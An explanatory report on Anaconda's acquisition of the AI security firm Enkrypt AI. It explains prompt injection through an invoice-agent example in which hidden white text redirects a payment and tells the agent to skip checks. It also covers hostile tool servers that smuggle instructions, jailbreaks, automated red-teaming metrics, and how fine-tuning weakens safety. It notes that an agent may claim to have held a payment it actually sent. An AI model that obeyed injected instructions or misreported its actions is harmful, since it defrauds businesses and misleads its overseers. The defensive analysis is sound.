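# Anaconda's acquisition of the AI security company Enkrypt AI

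## What did Anaconda buy, and on what terms?

Anaconda is a software company in Austin, Texas, that most of its users know as a distributor of Python, a programming language widely used in data science and AI. On 4 August 2026, it announced that it had bought Enkrypt AI, a small company in Boston. Enkrypt AI sells software that checks AI systems for faults before release, filters their inputs and outputs once they are running, and keeps records that a business can show to an auditor.

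In its press release, Anaconda (2026) did not disclose the price, whether it paid in cash or shares, or how many Enkrypt AI employees would join the company. As a private company, Anaconda has no general duty to publish the price.

The acquisition has probably closed, though neither company has given a closing date. Anaconda wrote in its press release that it "has acquired" Enkrypt AI. In a blog post the same day, the two chief executives, David DeSanto of Anaconda and Sahil Agarwal of Enkrypt AI, wrote that Anaconda "is acquiring" the company. A buyer can sign a deal months before it closes, but the difference here is probably just loose drafting. SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, also wrote "has acquired" the next day, but its report closely follows the press release and adds little independent evidence. Stronger evidence comes from the companies' websites. Enkrypt AI now has a banner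 reading "Enkrypt AI Joins Anaconda", and Anaconda tells customers on its product page that Enkrypt is now part of its security range.

### One invoice, step by step

An example helps explain what Enkrypt AI sells. Suppose a business receives a few hundred invoices a month and wants software to process them. The software uses a large language model ("model" from here on), an AI system that has learned from a huge amount of text to produce text, code or instructions in answer to a prompt. A model by itself can write "pay this supplier €4,800", but it can't move the money. So the business builds an agent, which is a model combined with software that lets it carry out a task in several steps by calling other programs. Each function the agent can call, such as opening a file or preparing a bank transfer, is a tool.

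In this example the tools sit on MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced in November 2024. The standard lets an agent find and call a tool that somebody else wrote, without new connecting code for every pair of agent and tool, but the drawback is that the tool's author may be a stranger.

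An invoice arrives as a PDF. The agent calls the file tool, which adds the invoice's text to the model's input. The model picks out the supplier, the amount and the bank account. It writes a request to the supplier database, and the answer is added to its input. Then it writes a call to the payment tool with the amount and account number, and the finance system either pays or holds the payment for a person to approve.

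Someone may have added a line in white type at the foot of the invoice PDF, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the model should use a new account and skip the database check. The model receives the company's instructions and the invoice text through the same channel and cannot reliably tell which has authority, so it may follow the invoice. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anaconda's blog post describes a similar attack, in which a manipulated document redirects an agent's tools and a single bad instruction leads to a wire transfer. Enkrypt AI's product for this point in the process is a guardrail, software outside the model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those that break a policy. A guardrail could check the invoice before the model receives it and the payment call before it goes out.

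(A guardrail against injection looks for text that tries to steer the model. A fraudster who simply prints the wrong bank account on a convincing invoice has written nothing of the kind, so that guardrail would have nothing to find. The database check might catch the fraud, or a person might.)

The model can also go wrong without an attacker. It may read "1.250" on a German invoice as one and a quarter, or produce an account number that is nowhere on the page, which is a hallucination. Or an employee may persuade it to break its rules, which is a jailbreak. Red teaming is meant to find these failures by deliberately trying to make the system fail before others do. Enkrypt AI advertises an automated version with more than 300 risk categories, including prompt injection and the misuse of tools. Customers can run it as a gate before each release and then on a schedule in live systems, according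 to Enkrypt AI's *Continuously break your Agents*. For the invoice agent, that would mean feeding it poisoned invoices and seeing which ones it pays. Red teaming only lists the failures it finds, so somebody still has to fix each one or write a guardrail against it.

The tools an agent uses can also create risks. The program behind the supplier lookup may contain a vulnerability, a fault that could let someone make it do what its owner does not allow, or its author may have written it as an attack. A hostile server can return the supplier's address followed by new instructions for the model, which Enkrypt AI calls response smuggling. A tool that works as intended may still give an agent too much power, such as the ability to send payments when it only needs to prepare them.

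Enkrypt AI's MCP scanner checks a server before anyone connects the agent to it. The free version on Enkrypt AI's *Secure Your MCP Servers Before Attackers Exploit* takes a public code repository, a software package or the address of a running server, and emails back a report with severity scores and suggested fixes. Anaconda built much of its announcement around results from 25,000 MCP servers. Enkrypt AI's MCP gateway sits between the agent and the servers while the agent is running. According to Enkrypt AI's *Open-source control plane for MCP tool traffic*, the gateway can change a tool call, block it, or hold it until a person approves. It also runs the guardrails on whatever the tools send back. It can hold actions such as deletions, administrative changes and transfers for review, so even if the poisoned invoice got past everything else, the gateway could still hold the call to send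 €4,800 to a new account until somebody in finance looked at it.

The scanner and the gateway work together through a list of approved servers. Enkrypt AI's *Roll out MCP across your enterprise* describes how a company scans its servers, approves the ones it trusts, assigns them to specific projects, and has the gateway enforce those choices. The invoice agent could then reach only the supplier database and the payment tool. The gateway is free and open source, but Enkrypt AI charges for related products and services, such as managed scanning, the central list, ready-made policies and security reviews by human experts.

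Enkrypt AI's compliance product, the Agent Policy Engine, turns a company's own rules and outside ones into controls that the other products apply. The outside rules include the EU AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. For the invoice agent, a finance department's rule that two people must approve any change of bank account could become a condition on the payment tool. The software also records who approved what, when and why, so the company can explain what happened if a bad payment goes out.

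One outside test suggests that checks are needed in so many places. Milliman, an actuarial and consulting firm, reported that DeepKeep, a security company, attacked an agent Milliman had developed. The agent relied on a single guardrail that sorted requests by topic. DeepKeep got past it in nearly every category of a standard list of agent risks, and Milliman concluded that an agent needs guardrails at several distinct points along its path. The result supports the general design, but DeepKeep did not test Enkrypt AI's products, so it does not show how well Enkrypt AI implements that design.

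### From chatbots to agents

Agarwal and Prashanth Harshangi, who became chief technology officer, founded Enkrypt AI in 2022. According to Fund/Build/Scale, a podcast about startups, they had met as doctoral students at Yale and were building models for large businesses at separate companies when they decided to work together on the bias and security problems they kept running into. Agarwal has a doctorate in applied mathematics and was previously chief AI officer at Accrete AI, where his clients included the US Department of Defense, according to *Sahil Agarwal*, a short biography from Anaconda.

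In February 2024 Enkrypt AI (2024) announced a seed round, the first substantial outside money a startup usually takes, of $2.35 million. The venture firm Boldcap led it, and Berkeley SkyDeck, Kubera VC and several others joined. At that point the company had no revenue, as VentureBeat reported, and was trying out its product with mid-sized and large businesses in fields such as finance and life sciences. (VentureBeat also put the founding in 2023. Everyone else, including the company, has 2022.)

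The product was Sentry, a gateway that carried every prompt and answer between a company's staff and the models they used. It could remove personal data, block jailbreaks and prompt injections, and control who had access to which model. The only performance figure available came from one large customer using Llama2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. Enkrypt AI found that jailbreaks worked 6% of the time without Sentry and 0.6% with it. That is a big drop, but the seller reported it itself, and only for one model that hardly anyone would choose today.

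In the invoice example, Sentry covered the model and mostly left the tools alone. This made sense in early 2024, when most businesses were still worrying about what employees typed into chatbots. As its customers moved to agents, Enkrypt AI extended its red teaming and guardrails to cover them, which it announced in April 2025 in the blog post *Securing AI Agents* (2025). At that year's RSA security conference, it also showed versions for images and audio and a product for converting written guidelines into technical controls. It introduced its MCP gateway in the same period, and was soon arguing on its blog that companies could no longer treat the governance of MCP traffic as optional.

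By the time of the sale, Enkrypt AI sold much more than the invoice agent needs. One product audits training data for sensitive or risky material before a model learns from it. Skill Sentinel scans "skills", the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities, for malware and hidden instructions. ClawPatrol is a plugin for the OpenClaw family of agents that blocks dangerous tool calls and checks every 60 seconds whether anyone has altered the files that guide the agent. Anaconda's product page also lists a public leaderboard that compares the safety of more than 300 models, and protection for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Kilo. Anaconda owns Kilo through another recent purchase.

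Enkrypt AI also came with a compliance integration partnership with OpenAI, which lets businesses connect Enkrypt AI's audit and guardrail controls to ChatGPT Enterprise. Anaconda promised that Anthropic's customers would "soon" be able to do the same.

Enkrypt AI looks like a very small organisation. Its team page, *Building Trust in the Agent Revolution, Together*, names 16 people besides interns, seven of them in sales or marketing, though the page may not list everyone. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Enkrypt AI Raise?* lists only one funding round, of $2.4 million in 2024, which must be the seed round with the amount rounded. A figure of about $14 million for a later round also circulates online, but it is undated, and no announcement from the company or an investor seems to support it. It is safer not to use that figure when estimating what Anaconda paid.

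KuppingerCole, a firm of technology analysts, assessed Enkrypt AI before the sale in *Generative AI Defense* (2025), a comparison of vendors. It liked the product's coverage of text, images and audio, the range of attacks in its testing library, and the choice between installing the software on customers' own machines and using it as a cloud service. It also noted that the company faced difficulty growing in a fast-moving market, had no presence in Asia-Pacific or Latin America, and offered no way to detect tampering with a model. A larger owner with an existing sales force can help with the first two problems. The third is a missing product feature, and Anaconda did not mention it in its announcement.

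### Terms for existing customers

In its press release, Anaconda told Enkrypt AI's customers that their existing products, plans and support would continue unchanged for now, and it repeats this in the Q&A on its product page. But it also wrote in the release that the two companies were working towards a unified platform, with details to follow.

Those two statements are compatible in the short run. But Anaconda did not say how long its promise would last, so customers cannot tell from it whether Enkrypt AI's products will still be sold separately in two years, or at what price. Users of the free gateway have more certainty, because Enkrypt AI released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone keep, run and alter the code they already have, whatever Anaconda does with the rest.

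## Why did a Python software distributor buy an AI security company?

Anaconda makes money by checking software that other people wrote. The businesses that pay it to check their Python code are starting to depend on models, agents and MCP servers, which also come mostly from other people. This explains much of the purchase. Anaconda also had a new chief executive, money it had raised partly for acquisitions, and reason to worry that coding agents would make a Python distributor less prominent.

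### Selling free software

The company began in 2012 as Continuum Analytics, and its main product was called Anaconda. It still used the old name in June 2017, when it reported more than 11 million downloads for the previous year, over eight million more than the year before that (Continuum Analytics, 2017). It later renamed itself after the product.

Python does fairly little by itself. Someone forecasting sales installs packages, which are bundles of code by other programmers, to read the spreadsheets, do the statistics and draw the charts. Each package needs other packages, often in particular versions, and two packages may need conflicting versions of the same one. Anaconda builds packages for different kinds of computer, tests them together, and delivers them through conda, a program that finds compatible versions.

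Most of this code is open source, so anyone can get it for free. Organisations pay Anaconda for support, package checks, and control over what their staff install. According to Anaconda's *Deploy AI With Confidence*, public collections contain more than 800,000 Python packages, while the company's own vetted collection has 19,000, or roughly one in forty. Anaconda scans each package for known vulnerabilities, malicious code and licence problems. It also logs what customers download, so if somebody later finds a serious fault in a package, a customer's security team can look up which machines have it.

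Checking takes time, so the vetted copy of a package arrives after the original. Anaconda's customers used to wait five months or more for a new version of PyTorch, a widely used package for building and training models, and some gave up and got it elsewhere. Anaconda set itself a target of 30 days in *Launch Week*, a set of product announcements from May 2026.

Anaconda's figures for its own reach are only a rough guide. It claims 95% of the Fortune 500 as users, but that figure doesn't measure how many pay. It also reported 21 billion total downloads in July 2025 and "21 billion downloads and growing" in August 2026.

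### From packages to models

In November 2025 Anaconda (2025) launched AI Catalyst, which applies the same business to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The catalogue opened with more than 50 models from Meta, Google, Mistral and others, according to the November issue of the company's newsletter, *Numerically Speaking* (2025). Each model comes with a risk profile and an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into it. Customers can set rules about which models their staff may use, based on criteria such as licence terms, known vulnerabilities and the computing power a model needs.

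A model is harder to check than a package. Most of it is a very large table of numbers. A scanner can look for malicious code hidden in the file, but it can't determine from the numbers whether the model will obey an instruction hidden in white text at the bottom of an invoice. Testing for that requires running the model. Anaconda included such tests in AI Catalyst and said they covered this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

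Anaconda was already doing a little of the same work as Enkrypt AI more than eight months before it bought the company, but only for a short list of models it had picked itself. Many businesses use closed models such as Claude or GPT, which outsiders cannot download and inspect, and connect them to tools from across the internet. AI Catalyst offered little for that kind of use. Enkrypt AI tests both closed and open models, and it had the MCP scanner and live guardrails that Anaconda lacked.

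### The money and the new chief executive

In July 2025, Anaconda (2025) announced that it had raised over $150 million. Insight Partners, a large software investor in New York, led the round, and Mubadala Capital also invested. Anaconda said it was profitable and had more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, the amount its current subscriptions would bring in over a year.

Anaconda planned to spend the new money on AI features, expansion abroad and "strategic acquisitions". Some of it was also meant to let current and former employees sell shares, so that part would not be available for the company to spend. Anaconda gave no prices when it announced its 2026 purchases, so the amount it spent on them can't be determined. Enkrypt AI was probably not a large purchase by comparison, since it is known to have raised little outside money.

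The same announcement described a future in which Anaconda grew beyond package management into a "comprehensive model hub". David DeSanto was not yet chief executive, so the move towards AI was not simply his idea. He seems to have taken over around October 2025, when Anaconda's *Numerically Speaking* (2025) mentioned "new leadership".

DeSanto had spent six years at GitLab and been its chief product officer. GitLab started as a place for programmers to store and share code, and over those years it added tools for testing, securing and releasing the code, sold as one product. Anaconda's 2026 purchases look a lot like the same plan starting from Python, except that GitLab built many of its tools itself and Anaconda has been buying them.

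### Three purchases in fourteen weeks

The first was Outerbounds, on 29 April 2026. It is the company behind Metaflow, an open-source program that began at Netflix and runs multi-step AI and data jobs.

The invoice agent shows why a business might want this. Suppose the agent handles 300 invoices a night and the supplier database stops responding at number 212. Software has to detect the failure and restart from 212 without paying the first 211 twice. It also has to find a free machine for the job and record which version of the model handled each invoice. Engineers call this work orchestration. Anaconda promised to keep developing Metaflow as an open-source project, and within about a month it was advertising a product called Anaconda Outerbounds.

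Anaconda's next acquisition was Kilo Code, on 15 July. Kilo is a coding agent that plans a change from a programmer's description, edits the files and looks for bugs. It works inside common code editors and can use more than 500 models from different suppliers. Anaconda (2026) reported that Kilo had grown from zero to over 3 million developers in sixteen months. One of its three founders, Sid Sijbrandij, also co-founded GitLab, so DeSanto was buying from a former colleague. Neither seems to have said who suggested the deal.

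Kilo matters to Anaconda partly as a defence, because it gives the company ownership of one of the places where agents choose which packages to install. Programmers who install packages by hand have to think about where they come from, but a programmer who asks an agent for a sales forecast may never find out which packages it installed. Whoever makes the agent therefore has a lot of influence over who supplies them. OpenAI, which develops models, has already entered Anaconda's market by buying Astral, the company behind uv, a popular tool for installing Python packages.

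In a post, Anaconda promised developers that Kilo would charge them the model supplier's rate with no markup, so Anaconda earns nothing on the tokens themselves. Kilo probably has to make its money from organisations that pay for controls such as lists of approved models, spending limits and audit logs. If so, Anaconda's income from coding agents depends on how much businesses care about governing them, and Enkrypt AI gives Anaconda more governance tools to sell.

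Enkrypt AI became the last of the three acquisitions on 4 August. The trade site Pulse 2.0 reported in *Anaconda Names Stewart Grierson CFO As Platform Expands Through 3 Acquisitions* that Anaconda then appointed a new finance chief, Stewart Grierson, who had held the same job at the security software company ArcSight. Anaconda, which now needs to work out how to charge for the businesses it bought, also set up an Office of the CEO with new departments for strategy, "monetization" and incubation.

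Anaconda has tended to describe each stage of its expansion as if it were the last. In April it claimed that, with Outerbounds, it had the only complete set of AI tools for businesses "under one roof". By July it had decided that the set also needed a coding agent, and in August it described Enkrypt AI's security layer as "required". The purchases may all be sensible, but Anaconda's announcements have used the word "complete" loosely.

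### Trillions of tokens

Anaconda used the phrase "the trillion-token enterprise" in the titles of both its July and August announcements. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that AI models read and write. Suppliers usually charge by the million tokens. At a dollar per million, a trillion tokens would cost a million dollars.

Agents use far more tokens than chatbots do, because an agent usually sends the model everything so far at each step. For example, an agent might start with 2,000 tokens of instructions and documents and add 1,000 more at every step (the numbers are invented, but not unusual). The model would process 2,000 tokens at the first step, 3,000 at the second, and 11,000 at the tenth. The ten steps would total 65,000 tokens, more than thirty times what a single question with the same documents would take.

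*AI on Your Own Terms*, the Kilo Code post in which the two chief executives explained the July deal, puts Kilo's traffic at almost 10 trillion tokens a month, or about 3.3 million for each of its 3 million developers. When Anaconda announced the Enkrypt AI deal, it wrote that business use had reached "nearly a trillion tokens per month", apparently meaning the heaviest users. A single business at that level would use about a tenth as much as all of Kilo's developers combined. There can't be many such businesses yet, so the phrase describes the customers Anaconda hopes to have.

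Rising token use creates a security problem because agents also take more actions, not because reading more text is dangerous in itself. If a large company runs 1,000 agents and each makes 200 tool calls a day, that adds up to 200,000 calls. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take more than 200 people working full time. If the company checks none of them and one call in 100,000 does real harm, it has two harmful calls every day. Some kind of automatic check is the obvious solution, and Enkrypt AI sells several.

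This argument seems right, but it works less well for predicting what a particular customer will buy, because token use is a poor guide to risk. A coding agent that rereads a large program all afternoon can use millions of tokens and change one line, while the invoice agent might use 20,000 and send a fraudster €4,800. Anaconda also sells ways to use fewer tokens, with savings of 30 to 50% among unnamed early customers who ran agents through its platform, according to the July post. Those savings presumably don't reduce risk by the same proportion.

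DeSanto and Agarwal gave a customer's story as their main example. An engineering team had done a year's work in under two months by building everything around one AI developer's models, but neither the team nor its managers could say with confidence that the work was secure. The customer is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the story, though it is plausible. It doesn't fit the product very well, because Enkrypt AI mainly tests models, agents and the tools they call, and somebody would still have to review the code if the worry is that an agent wrote a year's worth of bad code.

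### What Anaconda has joined up since August

When it announced the purchase, Anaconda wrote that its platform "now governs every step" from a programmer's first prompt to a running application, but further down it left the details of a unified platform for later. The joint blog post is also inconsistent, describing the security layer as already built into any agent that a customer builds on the platform, but elsewhere stating that the platform "is being built".

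On a generous reading, Anaconda had a product to sell for every step by August, and a customer who bought them all could cover most of the path. But a set of products is not necessarily one system with shared rules and records, and in September Anaconda's website menu still listed Enkrypt AI and Kilo as two separate new products.

By late November, Anaconda was advertising that Enkrypt AI could apply a company's policy to Kilo, blocking commands the company had not authorised and protecting sensitive data. This is the clearest link between two of the purchases. The link may not be close, because the same product does the same for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which Anaconda doesn't own. Anaconda's page for Kilo at about the same time did not mention Enkrypt AI, and neither page mentioned Outerbounds.

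The link between Kilo and Anaconda's packages is harder to judge. In July Anaconda said the deeper connection was "not a capability available today". By November it was selling Kilo with "500+ models and 19,000 vetted packages". That suggests progress, but a buyer can't tell from the page whether Kilo's agent will refuse packages from outside the collection or whether the customer simply gets access to both. Customers could probably have made part of the connection themselves. Since May Anaconda has offered an MCP server that lets coding agents install packages through conda and restricts them to sources their company allows, and Kilo can use MCP servers.

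Then there is the promise to give Anthropic's customers the kind of connection that ChatGPT Enterprise already has. The natural route would be Anthropic's Compliance API, through which security products can collect records of what a company's staff and agents do with Claude. Anthropic keeps a public list of the products that do this, in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. In late November it had more than 100 entries, and neither Anaconda nor Enkrypt AI was among them. They may be working on it, or have an arrangement that isn't on the list. (The controls for Claude Code are support for Anthropic's customers of a sort, but they cover one coding agent and not what the rest of the staff type into Claude.)

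No announcement of the unified platform seems to have followed by then either, although Anaconda could easily have added smaller connections in a software update without announcing them. Four months is not long for this kind of work, and Anaconda never gave a date, so it would be unfair to call the platform late.

### Is it a good business decision?

The case for buying Enkrypt AI rests mostly on Anaconda's existing customers. Anaconda already deals with the people in large companies who decide what software is safe to install, and it can now also offer them a way to check AI agents. Enkrypt AI had a broad range of products but few salespeople. Businesses are choosing their agents now, and Anaconda would have needed a long time to build the same range of products itself.

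Anaconda will have plenty of competition, however. Anthropic's list includes Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and a company that already pays one of them for security may not want another supplier. Anaconda's best selling point is probably that it gets involved earlier. Many of the products on that list monitor what people and agents do with Claude once it is in use, while Anaconda can influence which packages, models and tools go into an agent. A business that trusts Anaconda with Python may trust it with those choices too.

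Whether the three purchases are worth more together than apart will depend on how well Anaconda integrates its products. AI Catalyst has rules about which models people may run, Kilo has its own list of approved models, and Enkrypt AI has a policy engine. If these don't share settings, a bank that wants its staff to stop using a certain model has to make the same change three times, and will probably miss one eventually. Anaconda advertises "one policy engine" for everything Enkrypt AI does, but it has not shown that AI Catalyst and Kilo use the rules set there. Customers considering the whole range could ask to see a single change block a model in all three products.

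Enkrypt AI's small team would have to build this while supporting existing customers, finishing the Anthropic connection and keeping up with new attacks. Three sets of colleagues now want their products to work with Enkrypt AI's. Anaconda is much larger and can lend the team engineers, who would first have to learn how the products work.

Programmers adopted Kilo because it let them use any model they liked, but Anaconda wants to sell their employers a way to limit that choice. The two aims are compatible if employers set sensible limits and approve many models. In a comment on the July post, one long-time user wrote that acquisitions start well and then the new owner "injects its own direction", citing the coding tool Windsurf after Cognition bought it. This is only one comment, and the user wished Anaconda well. But Kilo is open source under the MIT licence and has many rivals, so programmers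 who come to share this concern can easily switch unless their employer allows only Kilo.

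## How does Enkrypt AI test a model or agent before release?

Enkrypt AI automates most of its red teaming. Its software writes prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour, sends them to the model or agent, judges the responses and counts the failures. People can do this by hand, but it takes a long time, and a business that updates its invoice agent every week can't bring in a team of testers each time.

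Automated testing may also find more weaknesses than manual testing. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 400 days of attacks on Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode lets people practise breaking AI systems. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Part of that gap is probably due to skill, because people who write scripts to attack chatbots tend to be better at attacking them.

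### From a list of harms to a score

Enkrypt AI starts a test by asking for the system's address, its type (bare model, chatbot or agent) and, for an agent, the tools it can call. The customer can add its own rules. For the invoice agent, one rule might forbid it to prepare a payment to an account missing from the supplier database.

The customer then chooses which harms to test for, either by picking from Enkrypt AI's risk categories or by naming a published framework, which the software maps to those categories. The software can suggest narrower topics within each category. According to Enkrypt AI's payload guide, the customer can edit these topics and review the test set before running any attacks. Doing so seems worthwhile, since a two-line description won't cover the customer's past incidents, such as a scare in the finance team over a changed account number.

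The next step is to write the test prompts. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes Enkrypt AI's method for doing this without a large stock of human-written examples. It starts with six broad kinds of harm, divides them into 32 narrower ones, and divides those again into about 300 topics. A model then writes material on each topic and turns it into test prompts. Working from a list of topics ensures some variety, because a model asked for 1,000 harmful requests at once tends to repeat itself. Developers can also use the results to train a model to refuse such requests.

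The software sends the prompts to the system, using whichever of 21 attack methods the customer has chosen. An agent should have a dummy payment tool for the test, because a successful attack on the real one would send money.

The next step is to decide which responses are unsafe. People can do this, but Enkrypt AI's product does it automatically, and *SAGE-RT* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes Enkrypt AI's October 2025 test of ten models on weapons-related requests. Two people rated each response, and attack success rates ranged from 2% to 96%, depending on the model and test.

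An automatic judge may wrongly flag a refusal that repeats part of the harmful request, or miss a wrong account number that looks like any other. To judge an agent, it also needs a record of the tool calls, because an agent can write "I have held this payment" after sending it. Enkrypt AI will score a customer's existing conversations, so the customer could have its own staff mark a hundred of them first and check how often the judge's scores match.

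The main result is the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that draw an unsafe response:

attack success rate = unsafe responses ÷ total attacks × 100%

If 12 of 300 attacks on the invoice agent succeed, the attack success rate is 4%. The report breaks this rate down by category and attack method, and the customer can look up each prompt with its response and verdict. These individual records are probably more useful than the overall rate, which counts a rude reply the same as a payment to a fraudster.

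Testers also count successful attacks differently, so buyers can't compare two vendors' rates without knowing how each one counts. In *SAGE-RT*, one unsafe response was enough to count a whole category as a success for the attacker. A model that failed one prompt in 100 in each of the 32 categories would score 100% by that method and 1% by the formula above. Palo Alto Networks runs each prompt several times but counts at most one success per prompt. If every attempt has a 5% chance of working, trying each prompt once gives a rate of about 5%, and trying it five times gives about 23%.

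### What do 300 categories cover?

Anaconda advertises Enkrypt AI's testing as covering "more than 300 attack categories". An older Enkrypt AI page, *AI Risk Detection with Red Teaming*, advertised more than 150. *AI Risk Categories*, part of Enkrypt AI's current documentation, lists eight categories and 35 sub-categories.

The larger number is probably a count of narrower topics. *SAGE-RT* had about 300 topics at its lowest level, and at the 2025 RSA conference Enkrypt AI called its 300 categories "domain specific", which suggests that some belong to particular industries. For example, Enkrypt AI says on its blog that it can write prompts to check whether a tax assistant violates US tax authority guidelines. The company doesn't seem to have published a list of all 300, so outsiders can't tell how much the categories overlap.

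The 35 published sub-categories include prompt injection and tool abuse, which matter most for the invoice agent. Others cover weapons, defamation, stereotyping and disparaging competitors. A few, such as slow responses, are ordinary reliability problems.

Other things being equal, more categories are better, but the count doesn't show how many prompts each category gets, which languages they are in, or whether they are any good. A tester could split "fraud" into 20 categories without writing any new prompts. The coverage map in Enkrypt AI's *Turn pre-release red teaming into a release gate and a training signal*, a service for AI developers, is more useful because it shows what the test covered by category, language, and medium (text, image or sound).

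A test's results also depend on its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran 22,500 automated attacks on five models for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, using the same attacking model but varying its instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions came from templates with worked examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. The templates differed in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the results nearly as much as the choice of model under test. Feffer and colleagues conclude that testers can't certify the absence of harms that their instructions never mentioned.

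### Models that change after the test

Businesses often alter an open-weight model before they use it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, such as a few thousand old invoices. They may also quantize it, which means compressing it by storing its numbers less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop. But 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, so the numbers are heavily rounded.

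Four Enkrypt AI researchers, including both founders, studied whether these changes make models less safe (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024, *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*). They ran an automated attack three times on each model, using 50 harmful requests across 32 categories, with GPT-4o as both attacker and judge.

Most of the fine-tuned models did badly. Meta's original Llama 3.1 had an attack success rate of 64%, and both fine-tuned versions had 100%. Llama 3 started at 62%. Three of its four fine-tuned versions reached 100%, while the fourth, which writes database queries, reached 68%. Qwen2 and Mistral were already at 100% before fine-tuning, so it could not raise their rates.

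A bank can't predict from these figures what will happen if it trains a model on invoices. Three of the fine-tuned models belong to the Dolphin family, whose developer removes refusals from the training data. The two models for writing database queries are closer to ordinary business use, but their results differed widely. One was only six points above its starting model, a difference of three prompts out of 50. The other was at 98%, against 60% for the programming model it came from.

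The results for quantization were more varied:

| Attack success rate | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 42% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 44% | 50% | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 60% | 50% | 90% |

Compressing to 2 bits clearly made all three models less safe. Kumar and colleagues also suggested that 4 or 8 bits might be a "sweet spot" that makes a model safer than the original, but Llama 2's results don't fit that pattern. With 50 prompts, two equally safe models can easily differ by almost 20 points by chance, so most of the differences in the 4-bit and 8-bit columns are weak evidence either way. The three runs don't seem to have reduced this uncertainty much. Every rate in the study is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with a single set of 50 prompts.

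The 48% for Llama 2 is also far above the 6% that Enkrypt AI had reported for a customer's Llama2-7B in February 2024. The model may have been set up differently, but the attack method probably explains more of the gap, because the attacking program in the study kept trying until it succeeded or ran out of attempts.

Later work supports the finding on fine-tuning. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety no matter how strong its original safety training was. Attacks on one 4-bit model succeeded 71.2% of the time after researchers trained it on 10 harmful examples, and 93.8% of the time after 100.

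Later tests give less support to the sweet spot. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 300 prompts per test. A simple 4-bit version complied with requests to deceive 53.67% of the time, up from 42.67% before compression, while its truthfulness score barely changed. Its compliance with other harmful requests rose from 14.67% to 19%, which could be due to chance. That rate fell to 11% with AWQ, another compression method that also usually uses 4 bits, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how compression affects compliance.

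In their tests of the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.67% to 77.56% in the 4-bit version, but 42% of its responses had become so repetitive that the researchers classed them as incoherent. Such a score can be misleading, because some of the "unsafe" responses may have been useless to anyone who wanted to do harm.

Many models that people download have gone through both changes, and researchers have mostly studied them separately, as *AQUA-LLM* (2025) pointed out. (It also cites Enkrypt AI's study as evidence on the combination, but the study doesn't list any model as both fine-tuned and quantized.)

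The risk profiles in Anaconda's AI Catalyst describe the models as Anaconda tested them, so a profile may no longer apply if a customer fine-tunes a model on old invoices and then compresses it to run on a cheaper machine. Anaconda acknowledged in the joint post on the acquisition that the flexibility of open-weight models can introduce unexpected safety problems. With Enkrypt AI, it can sell the customer another test after the changes, which is when Agnihotri and colleagues recommend testing again.

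### How much does a clean result prove?

Suppose the invoice agent withstands all 300 attacks in a test. If its true failure rate is *p*, it has a 1 − *p* chance of withstanding one randomly chosen attack and a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of withstanding 300 independent ones, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. With a perfect score, we can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not 1% itself. At that rate, about ten of 1,000 similar attacks over the next year would succeed.

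Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three, which is to divide 3 by the number of tests. It works well for large numbers, and 3 ÷ 300 gives the same 1%. For very small tests the full calculation is better:

| Attacks, all passed | Failure rate the result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

An earlier version of Enkrypt AI's *Configuration Reference* set the default at 100 prompts and the maximum at 1,000. Enkrypt AI's example request for the current version has a limit of 250. These numbers are reasonable for an overall score, but they leave few prompts for each category. If 300 prompts are spread evenly over 35 sub-categories, each gets eight or nine. With 300 categories, each gets only one, so a model that fails 95% of the time in a category still has a one in 20 chance of passing it.

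An attack success rate is less reliable when it is based on few prompts. A sample report in Enkrypt AI's *Get Task Results Summary* gives a success rate of 0% for attacks on weapons topics, based on three prompts. Other companies also use small samples. Microsoft has a default scan with ten prompts in each of four categories.

Even the 1% is too low unless the 300 attacks are independent and the judge catches every failure. Prompts that one model writes from one list are likely to resemble each other, so 300 of them may contain much less information than 300 independent prompts. If the judge misses a fifth of the unsafe responses, the 1% becomes 1.25%.

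The bigger problem is that real attackers don't choose attacks at random. They look for the weakest point, try again when something fails, and learn from the response. Even blind repetition helps them, because an attack with a 1% chance of working each time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. On Crucible, Mulla and colleagues found that only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. Dreadnode designed those challenges as puzzles, so real systems may hold up better, but a per-attempt success rate alone doesn't show how often persistent attackers eventually succeed. A fraudster who finds one invoice that works can also send it to every company that uses the same agent.

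Some of Enkrypt AI's attack methods adapt to the target's responses, which makes the test more realistic. But the score still only measures how well the agent resists one automated attacker with a limited budget. An attacker with more time or a better idea may have much more success against the same agent.

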